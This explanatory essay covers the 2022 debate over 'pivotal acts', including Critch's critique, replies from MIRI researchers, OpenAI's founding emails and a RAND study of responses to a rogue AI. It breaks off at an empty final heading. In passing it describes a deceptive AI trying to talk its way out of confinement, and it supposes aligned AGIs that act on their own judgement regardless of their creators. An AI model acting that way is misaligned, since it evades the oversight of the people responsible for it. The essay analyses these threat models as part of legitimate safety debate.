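# Pivotal Acts or Pivotal Processes: Andrew Critch's 2022 Critique and the Replies to It

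## What a pivotal act is and how the 2022 dispute began

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a decisive step by a single actor, normally with the help of very advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that would destroy humanity. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published two essays against the most aggressive version of the idea, in which an AI developer uses its own system to shut down all its rivals by force. Yudkowsky and several others disagreed, some in comments under the essays and some in their own posts. The dispute was partly about what the phrase meant and partly about what would happen, mainly how fast dangerous AI would spread and whether governments could do anything about it in time.

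### Why anyone would look for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Yudkowsky did not expect such a system to stop at the human level. The first item in his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after a day or so of playing against itself.

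An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system but could be fatal in one far more capable than people, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, and people compete for resources and might interfere. Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers aligned it very carefully. The MIRI researchers were more pessimistic. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Yudkowsky's standard for success was correspondingly low: he would accept an AGI that did one world-saving job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was hard largely because developers have to get the first really dangerous system right. If it kills everyone, they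 can't learn from the mistake and try again.

Even if the first group to build AGI has a machine that follows instructions and harms nobody, rival projects will carry on. The chips they need are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. The first machine's good behaviour would not stop the sixth group from making a fatal mistake. If harmlessness were all anyone needed, he remarked, you could use a sponge. He also didn't think it would be enough for the biggest developers to hold back together. That would delay the danger, but cheaper computing would keep bringing AGI within reach of weaker and weaker groups unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

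The acute risk period is the time during which some developer could destroy humanity by building misaligned AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. In a September 2021 text chat with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, Yudkowsky guessed that in the best case there would be between three months and two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. Someone would have to end the acute risk period in that time. Yudkowsky added that if people could do this without a superintelligence, they could do it now, and that as far as he could tell no such option existed.

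Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later summarized the inference in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). If everyone dies once AGI capable of scientific and engineering work spreads widely, the obvious use for an early one, supposing it makes sense to build it at all, is to prevent the others from destroying the world, which would be the pivotal act. Bensinger added that doing this safely looks very difficult, so the argument does not show that such an act would work.

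In 2022, "pivotal act" commonly meant one actor's decisive step to end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's formal definition, which Raymond Arnold quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), covers actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. The actor is also supposed to decide nothing beyond ending the danger. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares wrote that whoever stabilises the situation should then hand the larger questions back to some process that leaves room for moral growth, and should not lock in the opinions of any company or nation.

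### Melting all the GPUs

The standard example of a pivotal act is melting or burning every GPU in the world. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI, so without them every AGI project would stop. In the version Yudkowsky gave Ngo, an AGI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs.

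He denied in the same message that this was his plan, because machines loose in the open world would meet endless complications, and making an AI handle all of them safely would take far more alignment work than some other act of similar power. He had such an act in mind but did not say what it was, only that it too lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public and officials regard as respectable at a given time. He therefore used the GPU example to show how powerful the act would have to be and how shocking it would sound, while still being able to tell anyone who objected that he did not intend to do it.

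In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He pointed out that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right answer, and he could not deny advocating it. He also used the example to test proposals for aligning AI, by asking how each would help align a system strong enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many clever-sounding proposals failed this test because the system either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if it could.

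In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky was looking for a better example, the least dangerous task that was still powerful enough. Ngo suggested having the AGI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was worse than engineering tiny machines because it seemed to require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous subjects for a powerful mind to think about. He said that if there had been a way to save the world with an AI that only proved mathematical theorems, it would have trumped every other line of research.

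People took the illustration in different ways. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the first of the two essays, describes people at community events who said that some AI lab should "just melt all the chip fabs" (the factories that make the chips) as soon as it had AGI. When pressed, many said that of course they didn't mean it, but by Critch's count at least a dozen others did. After reading *AGI Ruin*, Critch was still not sure whether Yudkowsky was recommending that AGI developers plan to burn other people's GPUs, and wrote that one could certainly read it that way. Yudkowsky answered in a comment that he had chosen the phrase "to be frank about these things being scary". The denial was on record from the start, but fewer people seem to have heard it than heard the illustration.

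### The people and the forums

Almost all of this took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a discussion forum for people interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many people read both sites, and Critch posted both essays on each. Comments there can be as long and carefully argued as the posts, and some of the main replies to Critch exist only as comments.

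Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and had earlier worked at MIRI. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was its best-known writer and had been warning about advanced AI for about two decades. Soares, who posts under the name So8res, was MIRI's executive director. Bensinger handled MIRI's research communications and edited many of Soares's posts, including most of those relevant to this dispute.

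John Wentworth was an independent alignment researcher. His main project was based on the conjecture that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts a mind will find useful, so people might be able to understand even an alien mind's concepts. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares counted this project among the few aimed at what he saw as the central problem, though he doubted it would succeed. Arnold, who posts as Raemon, worked on the LessWrong site.

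None of them ran a leading AI company. Critch wrote, with some relief, that successful companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the view he was criticizing.

### April to October 2022

The term was some years old by then. Arnold traced it to a 2015 article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, but recalled hearing people discuss it only from 2020 onward. It became more widely used with the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021), a series of largely unedited chat logs in which researchers from several organisations argued about how hard alignment would be. The conversation with Ngo opened the series and is dated 15 November 2021 in LessWrong's index of posts on pivotal acts.

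Critch published the first essay on 19 April 2022. He had heard dozens of people argue for shutting down rival projects, and he wanted to refute that argument and cut down on the ambiguous joking.

*AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June, claims in its sixth item that developers must align an AGI well enough to perform some pivotal act, and in its seventh that no act weak enough to be safe would suffice. In a note on 7 June, Arnold said he thought most people had picked up the term from context without reading the definition, and complained that some were using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades.

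Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), was published on 17 June, partly in answer to *AGI Ruin*. Critch quoted the passage on weak acts and agreed with it, but concluded that if an act that big is unsafe for any single actor, people should stop looking for a single actor. He used "pivotal outcome" for a state of the world that puts humanity on a safe path, however it comes about, and "pivotal process" for his preferred route, in which many institutions each make part of the change. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Critch's example of a pivotal outcome was too vague for anyone to judge whether it was less frightening than burning GPUs. Another commenter guessed that most people who believed a pivotal act necessary were unwilling to say so. This commenter wanted able people to debate the question seriously, with scenarios, probabilities and fallback plans.

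Soares's posts widened the argument over the following months. His 12 July survey of other researchers' plans includes a short imaginary dialogue with Critch about political solutions. Soares warned readers that he was probably misrepresenting people in such dialogues. He endorsed attempts at cooperation between AGI developers, though he thought they had little chance of success. His 27 July post, the one with the 90% figure, is mostly a list of things that all have to go right. For example, there must be some way of deploying an early AGI that prevents the world from being destroyed, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it.

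Soares published two more posts in October. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), posted on 6 October, argued that a frightening but survivable AI accident probably wouldn't make governments respond sensibly. The post on fingerprints reached the EA Forum on 8 October (UTC). Soares had often said that some people would probably need to do a pivotal act, and others had objected that no small group should have so much control over the future. He agreed about the danger but thought that somebody would have to act anyway.

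### The two positions

Critch argued that AI developers should not plan to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, because the intention alone does damage long before anyone can act on it. He thought humanity does need a change of that size, but that many institutions should bring it about together.

Critch's opponents thought a single decisive act may well be necessary, because they saw no joint effort on course to end the acute risk period before somebody built an AGI that killed everyone. They also wanted people to keep discussing such acts openly, so that there would be a thought-out plan if such an act became necessary.

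## Critch's case against intending a pivotal act

Critch aimed *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* at something narrower than its title suggests. He asks readers to imagine running an institution that plans to use AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project in the world, either on its own or through an ally it will pick later. He counts this as a forcible shutdown plan if its method violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to, even without violence. A developer might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might also flood the media with machine-written campaigns to turn the law against its competitors, or demonstrate some frightening capability and tell them to stop "or else".

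Unlike Critch's other examples, the media campaign could be mistaken for ordinary competition. Companies often lobby against each other, and Critch did not say where automated persuasion becomes sabotage. The rest of his argument is about the other examples.

Critch objected to AGI developers taking on the job of forcibly shutting down a runaway technology, and to their intending it for years before they could do it. He did not conclude that nobody should prepare for such a shutdown. His essay criticises first the plan's consequences and then the argument people give for it. He told readers to start with whichever they cared about more, because he expected the wrong starting point to put some of them off. The two criticisms are largely independent, since the plan could ruin the organisation that adopted it even if the argument for it were flawless.

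### Hiring people who will go along with it

Critch argued that the problems start with recruitment, because a developer intending a pivotal act needs staff who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, or at least tolerate colleagues who do. He expected such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and struggle to collaborate with them in good faith. Those institutions would notice and stop wanting to help.

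He thought the distrust would then turn inward. A small founding team knows who "us" is, but a growing company hires outsiders and loses people to rivals, so "us against the world" becomes hard to sustain. When a new employee disagrees with the official view, colleagues may wonder whether they would betray the plan.

Suppose the company does get a powerful technology. Its staff have waited years to make a difference with it, and they know competitors might soon be able to stop them or defend themselves. Critch predicted that it would be hard to keep such a team from doing something rash that made extinction more likely.

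In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added the point of view of a technology company's chief executive, who would have to hire and empower developers willing to violate other companies' property, and even national borders, for what they see as the greater good. Because nothing would confine that willingness to approved targets, the executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against the company. Critch called this a lab full of people who think like "villains", a word he took from Wentworth. In a comment on the first essay, Wentworth had written that he sometimes advised people to think of themselves as villains, because most people's idea of a hero comes from fiction, where heroes do stupid things and never sacrifice one bystander to save ten.

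These are all predictions, and Critch gave no example of an organisation that had tried such a plan and collapsed. Armies and intelligence services recruit for hostile work and mostly stay intact, but they have legal authority, a chain of command that outsiders recognize, and punishments for members who choose their own targets. A private company planning to destroy other companies' hardware would lack these, so the analogy supports Critch's case more than it weakens it. The thumb drive is probably his best point here, because it doesn't depend on what anyone outside the company knows.

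One LessWrong commenter agreed that it would be very dangerous to rush into a pivotal act without being sure of one's own AI, but thought a team could deal with this by simply weighing the risk that its AI was misaligned against the risk that somebody else would build a worse one while it waited. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get this systematically wrong. Critch's account of hiring gives one, since the people weighing the risks would have joined the team in order to act.

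### Racing and fear

The plan also affects the other developers. If they believe that one company intends to shut down all the rest, the contest becomes winner-takes-all. Each wants to keep some control over the future and to try its own pet theory of how to make AI safe. Critch expected an effect he called racing, in which developers become more desperate and take more risks, with less safety overall.

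The effect he called fear would arise because employees change jobs and talk, so rivals would learn that the company was prepared to cross their property boundaries. They would then fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt people nearby. In the second essay he described another fear, that a lab intending to burn the world's GPUs would accidentally destroy the world in the attempt. This fear would give every other lab a reason to carry out its own pivotal act first.

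Critch did not put the racing effect in symbols, but it can be written as a simple formula. Suppose a developer values finishing first at V and finishing second at W, and that skipping a safety test would raise its chance of finishing first by p. The developer then gains p × (V − W) by skipping the test, which it must weigh against the added danger. In an ordinary commercial race, W may be quite large because the second-best company can still sell its product. If the leader intends to destroy everyone else's hardware, W falls to roughly zero and skipping the test becomes more tempting. The size of this increase depends on how much rivals valued second place before they heard of the plan.

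Critch argued that merely intending a pivotal act is enough to cause racing and fear. He also thought the act itself was too dangerous, because invading other people's property is already threatening, and the AGI doing it might be deceiving the people who gave the order. A LessWrong commenter added that a deceptive AI trying to talk its way out of confinement would probably offer to stop all the bad AI companies.

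### The argument Critch called fallacious

In outline, the argument that Critch set out to refute goes:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes a safe one, but the group allows other projects to keep running, one of those projects will probably end up building an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build weapons against the other groups' hardware.

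The weapons might be nanotechnology that targets GPUs, or drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) charges, which burn out electronics.

Critch accepted the first step. He also accepted the second, but wanted to replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", and his objection rests on that change. In the original wording, the first group is the only party that could stop the others, so it seems to follow that the first group must. If "the world" is doing the allowing, somebody else might stop them. Critch suggested that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't have to do everything by itself at the last minute.

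A commenter on the EA Forum doubted even the second step. They suggested that the makers of a safe AGI might protect people while other projects carried on, for instance by deploying vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring AIs that tried to do harm, or helping others reach agreements. The commenter later conceded a major limitation, that a less cautious project might overtake the safe one because care takes time. Critch and the people he was criticizing both accepted the second step, so their disagreement was not about it.

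It depended on a premise that the three steps leave out, which is that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. Suppose the first group's AGI is safe, as the argument assumes, that the group can use it to stop the others, and that people who can prevent human extinction ought to do so. If nobody else will act in time, the group should. The choice of weapon would need a further argument. With the extra premise the reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise.

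One commenter under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* wrote that advocates of pivotal acts were much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and getting global institutions to act on it, and were not committing a fallacy. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action is harmful, but added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another guessed that many advocates thought a pivotal act was unlikely to succeed, and preferred it only because they thought regulation was even less likely to.

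Critch's own essay contains the missing premise. When he pressed the people who weren't joking, they typically answered that AGI labs should of course use force, "because otherwise it won't get done". They had considered the possibility that someone else might act and thought it hopeless, perhaps too quickly. So "fallacy" is the wrong word for the reasoning of at least some of the people Critch had in mind, and the question is whether outsiders would act on the evidence in time.

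Even with the premise added, the argument supports less than a forcible shutdown plan. It justifies action by a group that already has a safe AGI and can't expect anyone else to step in, but not a company organising itself around that moment for years beforehand. If doing so makes rivals race, the moment may never arrive. Critch complained directly to Wentworth that people were analysing the act as if nothing had led up to it. Wentworth accepted that the intention would cause problems but wanted Critch to compare them with the difficulty of getting governments to act jointly.

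### Who should be able to destroy the hardware

In the third part of the essay, Critch separates two ideas that he thought people were confusing. Idea A, which he labelled "Alright", is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear EMPs that people could deploy quickly and widely. The emergency might be an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. Idea B, which he labelled "Bad", is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

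Critch accepted Idea A because, if somebody has to shut down a runaway AI, a weapon that disables only hardware is much better than explosives or a brainwashing campaign. He thought most well-intentioned people arrived at Idea B by correctly noticing that such a weapon would be useful, and then giving the job to whoever was building the AGI. He rejected Idea B because it would cause racing and fear beforehand, and because using an AGI for the attack would be dangerous.

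Idea A includes destroying a country's computers if that country is careless with AGI, so Critch cannot have objected to force in general. He cared about who would use it and who had agreed to it. He had first written of supporting "legitimate" global regulation, but a reader objected that the word blurred together several different complaints, such as that something doesn't work, that a regulator hasn't approved it, or that the boss won't allow it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback so far and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

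That only partly helps, because the irresponsible nation in Critch's example presumably doesn't consent to losing its hardware. He seems to have wanted agreement from enough other parties to keep the attack from looking like one company's private project. Rivals might well find that less frightening. A government that destroys a data centre under a treaty or a published law can, unlike a company with a secret plan, tell everyone in advance what would provoke it.

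Yudkowsky replied that Idea A was plainly impossible in the real world, but that if Critch managed it anyway, he would give him credit and change how he talked about pivotal acts. Another commenter saw a problem with keeping Idea B in reserve in case the authorities failed to act. The developer would have to keep calculating when to give up on them, and the answer might be "very soon", which would make Idea B the main plan. Rivals would see this too, and they would have much the same reason to fear a fallback without a fixed trigger as an outright plan.

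### Would the intention make much difference?

One LessWrong commenter didn't believe that intending to perform a pivotal act was a significant cause of racing, because developers already had more than enough reasons to race, most obviously money. The commenter also thought that most advocates would see much less need for a pivotal act if people could stop the existing race.

This doesn't refute Critch, who was talking about how desperate the race would become, because another cause can still make a race worse when it already has several. But it limits what developers could achieve by giving up the plan. In terms of V and W, the commenter would be right if rivals already regarded second place as nearly worthless, since they would then have little to lose from a threat to destroy their hardware. A company that expected to survive comfortably in second place would have much more to lose.

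A late commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argued instead that an organisation's earlier attitude to pivotal acts would be largely irrelevant once it had an aligned AGI. If the AGI acted on its own judgement, it would carry out a pivotal act alone when that was best and work through many institutions when that was better. If it were more like an obedient tool, the organisation would still ask it what to do, and its advice could overturn an earlier plan to act alone or a promise never to do so. Since rivals could foresee this, the commenter didn't expect the organisation's attitude to affect the race either.

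This reply can reassure rivals only if they expect the AGI to be aligned. On Critch's account, they are afraid partly because the other lab might destroy the world by mistake, and a promise of excellent advice from the AGI if it turns out to be safe doesn't remove that fear. The reply also doesn't address the company's internal troubles, which start with the first hires, long before there is any AGI to consult.

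It is also hard to reconcile with the kind of AGI that Yudkowsky hoped to use, which would have a narrow task and no detailed model of human psychology. Such a system might be able to design microscopic machines but be useless as an adviser on world politics. Another commenter made a similar point about the AI that talks its way out of confinement. If it can argue about the world's strategic situation, the commenter reasoned, then either its makers have made it far too capable to be safe, or they have already solved alignment for more limited systems and are no longer in a hurry.

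The commenter on the first essay who thought the race had enough causes also suggested that some aligned AGIs might perform a pivotal act regardless of what their creators thought, and that other labs would take this into account. If so, rivals have reason to fear any leading developer, even one that has promised to leave them alone. That would weaken Critch's case, because changing developers' intentions would remove only part of the fear.

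A third objection was that Critch was making things worse himself. If fear of these intentions does the damage, an essay drawing attention to them in a very negative light will spread that fear. The objection has some merit, since more people know about an idea after two essays against it. But Critch named no company that held the view and wrote that the successful ones did not hold it, which ought to reassure their rivals. Keeping quiet would also help only if the plan would otherwise stay secret.

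Rivals could learn that a company intends a pivotal act by hiring its former employees, which was the channel Critch had in mind. A commenter with an engineering background argued that building nanotechnology would also give the plan away, because it would take a large factory, custom machines, months of waiting for parts, and many contractors, and eventually a technician would get drunk in a bar and brag about it. If that is right, a physical plan would be hard to hide once the company started preparing for it. Software sabotage would leave fewer traces, and a plan known only to two or three executives and never written down would leave almost none.

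Keeping the plan well hidden would spare the company most of the racing and fear until the secret came out. It would also make the hiring problem worse, because the company would have to find people willing to join the plan without telling them what it was. Rivals without definite knowledge will still guess at a company's plans from its abilities and its leaders' behavior. They may suspect a plan that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and a company with no such plan can't easily prove it.

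Another commenter proposed keeping the idea of a pivotal act while avoiding a race. Nobody would found a company to carry one out, but everyone would accept that a good person who happened to end up with a sufficiently powerful AI should use it to do so. Good people would then have no need to race each other, because each would be equally happy for another good person to get there first. The idea is attractive and might work among people who trust each other completely, but the founders of OpenAI did not have that trust.

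### What OpenAI's founders were afraid of

OpenAI's early emails offer a partial test, because they record what people at one AI developer wrote privately about a rival years before Critch published on the subject. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, on LessWrong, compiles the emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and through OpenAI's own blog.

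On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked about starting a Manhattan Project for AI. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory. By December he and Musk had founded OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others.

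The fear soon affected how much money OpenAI promised and paid. Musk insisted that it announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, since $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the new staff large counteroffers, he proposed a raise for all of them. The day after the launch, each got another $100,000 a year. In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk for guidance on salaries, and Musk told him to go higher. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

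In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, including the best AI results every year, more than eight times as many GPUs as soon as possible, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. This is close to the behaviour Critch predicted, in which people who fear that a rival will control the future try to take control of it first.

The founders then began to fear each other while negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk would control at the start, though he had told them his control would change quickly. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator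 if he chose. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". Nine minutes later Musk replied that this was the final straw and that discussions were over.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). In July 2026, he said that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI and had ended up speeding up the race (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He also pointed to Anthropic, now one of the leaders, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI. Musk competes with OpenAI and has spent years in court against it, so he has reasons to describe its founding as a mistake. But there are more companies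 in the race than there would have been without OpenAI.

These emails are good evidence that fear of someone else's control over AGI can make people race. They are weaker evidence that this fear makes people careless, which Critch's argument also depends on. In January 2018 Brockman was urging more work on safety and wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He was writing to a funder he wanted to impress, so what he wrote may not reliably show how the company behaved. But nothing in the archive shows the founders dropping a safety measure out of fear of DeepMind.

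The fear was also mixed with ordinary ambition. In January 2018 Musk complained that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He evidently thought second place was worth almost nothing, even though nobody had threatened his hardware. That supports the commenter who said the race already had enough causes. The emails are not a neutral selection, because lawyers chose some of them for a lawsuit and OpenAI published others to show its side of the story.

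We can learn very little from the emails about how rivals react to an avowed plan, because they contain no statement by DeepMind that it meant to shut anybody down, only Musk's description of its philosophy. Readers of the archive had to guess why the founders had singled out Hassabis. One noted that he was a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that people win by betraying their allies at the right moment. An announced plan might have frightened the founders much more, or they might already have been as frightened as they were going to get.

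The archive does contain one announced plan, a promise to do the reverse. In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". If Critch was right about racing, a promise like this should have calmed rivals, at least those who believed it and expected to qualify. The emails don't record what any rival thought.

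## Critch's case for a pivotal process

In April 2022 Critch argued that AI developers should not plan pivotal acts. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he described the pivotal process he wanted humanity to pursue instead.

### Outcomes, acts and processes

Critch calls one large action by a single actor a pivotal act if it brings about a pivotal outcome. When several people and institutions each do part of the work to bring about such an outcome, and none does all of it, he calls their combined efforts a pivotal process.

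One reader of the essay imagined a LessWrong comment that shifts the discussion and, through a long chain of consequences, leads people to solve alignment. The reader asked whether this involved a pivotal act and, if so, what the act was. The answer is fairly clear under Critch's definitions. The comment led to a pivotal outcome but was not a pivotal act, because many other people still had to do their parts.

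It is harder to classify a change that one government designs, pays for and pressures its allies to join. It would count as a process because many institutions would take part, but a country that gave in to the pressure might see little difference between the change and a single actor's plan.

### The AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure, including satellites and small connected devices in homes and factories. The internet also gains a distributed network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, which physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents.

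One institution could impose all this on the world by designing the emitters, installing them in other countries and deciding when they fire. Critch counted that as a pivotal act, with all the trouble he expected such plans to cause. Several states and companies could instead divide the work, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. Critch would call this a pivotal process, even though the machinery at the end could be exactly the same.

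Critch asked readers to assume, without arguing for it, that the immune system would make humanity safe. He wrote that it needed many more details and improvements to be adequate. He wanted to compare two ways of reaching the same outcome, and the comparison didn't depend much on whether that outcome was quite right. He also didn't predict that humanity would manage the joint version, which would require solving "a ton of coordination problems".

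### One passage, two conclusions

Critch and Yudkowsky both relied on the same passage of *AGI Ruin*, about the hope for a weak pivotal act. In such an act, people would use an AGI too weak to be dangerous to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, something that for some reason they couldn't do today without AI. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had found one because "nothing like that exists". He argued that stopping every other AGI project takes a great deal of power, and that weakness can't make an AI with that much power safe.

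One of his examples of a weak measure was having GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be cool, but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later, or that an open-source group would do it within a year if somebody stopped Facebook.

Critch called the point about weak acts correct and important, and said it covered most of his reasons for opposing unilateral action. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion a few sentences later. He argued that people can't stop the other developers by themselves, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. He concluded that people will have to use an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out how to do, so somebody has to learn how to align it.

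Neither conclusion follows solely from the shared premise that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to end the danger. Yudkowsky's case for a powerful AI also relied on the claim that the other developers would keep resisting. Critch assumed that at least some of them, and some governments, could come to want the change. The more of them did, the less power anyone would need, because there would be fewer people to overcome. If every developer agreed, they could all stop without an AI forcing them to.

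Critch's inference has its own gap, because Yudkowsky was writing about how powerful the AI has to be, and Critch applied the point to how many actors are in charge. A superhuman AI that nobody has managed to align is just as dangerous if twenty governments own it jointly. Sharing the work helps only if each participant can then do its part with laws, ordinary engineering and AI too weak to do much harm. Much of the immune system seems to fit this description, since ordinary engineers can build emitters and secure satellites, but the part that has to recognize a rogue AI probably doesn't.

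### Whether a process would be safer and easier

Critch claimed that a process is safer because it can change the world piecemeal rather than all at once. He didn't explain why that helps, but presumably it lets people learn from small mistakes. If a country installs the first emitters and one accidentally destroys a hospital's computers, other countries can wait for a fix before installing their own. An institution that switched on a worldwide network in one day would make the same mistake everywhere.

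However, a partly built immune system may not protect anyone. Each machine that gets better security helps a little, because it leaves a rogue AI with fewer places to go. But if the emitters cover nine countries out of ten, a rogue AI can still run in the tenth, so most of the protection may arrive only when the network is nearly complete. Until then, the world would have the risk of accidents without much of the benefit.

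He also claimed that a process is easier because the participants won't keep alarming others by seeming to want to change the whole world by themselves, and because nobody has to fill an AI lab with staff who think like villains. He conceded that getting an outcome through many actors is usually harder. He evidently thought that having fewer enemies and better colleagues would outweigh the extra coordination, but he gave no argument that it would.

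The absence of alarm also depends on consent, because a government that had declined to join might be very alarmed to see its neighbours installing devices that destroy computers. Somebody would still have to be recruited to operate those devices, though perhaps as a public official with written rules and a supervisor.

Some later evidence suggests that acting alone would not be easy either. Michael Vermeer's 2025 paper for the policy research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options the United States might have for acting alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, or releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

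None of these looked reliable. Vermeer estimated that it would take about 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The internet has too many redundant routes for one country to shut it down, and many of the companies that run its backbone are outside the United States. Vermeer set aside high-powered microwave attacks, probably the closest thing to Critch's emitters, because they would be hard to scale up worldwide. He concluded that countries that had planned together beforehand might instead be able to respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels.

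That supports Critch on governments with present-day tools, but Yudkowsky was thinking of an actor with an aligned AGI, which might have much better tools. Vermeer thought the specialised AI programs were the most promising of the three options, although very speculative. He also worried that a program independent enough to beat a rogue AI might be too independent for people to control, which is close to Yudkowsky's reason for thinking no weak pivotal act exists.

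### Two senses of "safer"

Rob Bensinger objected to the word "safer" in a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A choice can be safer because it is less likely to cause a bad outcome, or because it is less likely to be followed by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he said banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a test would hurt somebody, but the lack of testing led to far more harm than the tests would have.

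Bensinger was mildly sceptical that refusing to attempt pivotal acts would make people safer even from the projects that refused, and much more sceptical that it would make them safer overall. Extra approvals and delays make an AGI project "safer" in a narrow sense if they slow it until it no longer matters, but then a less careful project builds AGI first.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on this. Suppose one company's pivotal act has a 30% chance of destroying the world and otherwise ends the danger at once. A joint process has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, but there is a 40% chance that some other developer builds a fatal AGI before the process is complete. The process's total risk is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.40, or about 41%, so the pivotal act is safer. With the other figures unchanged, the process is safer only if the chance of another developer building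 a fatal AGI first is below about 29%.

Critch could fairly say that the 30% leaves out the harm a company does by intending the act for years beforehand. He could add that a process might lower the other risk, because the institutions taking part would restrain careless developers as well as careful ones. Bensinger's warning applies most clearly to a rule that only careful projects obey. He favoured sane, non-adversarial ways of slowing the whole field, but opposed slowing a particular careful project while it was building, aligning and deploying its AGI, because he expected careful projects to already be much slower than careless ones.

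The FDA example also understates the risk of pivotal acts. A laboratory can withdraw a faulty test that misleads a patient, but a faulty pivotal act might kill everyone, so caution could prevent as much harm as it allows. Bensinger knew this, and told developers "first and foremost" not to destroy the world themselves. But he was right that Critch had argued mainly for the narrow sense. Even if a process is less likely to cause a disaster, it might not finish in time to prevent one.

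### Who would run it

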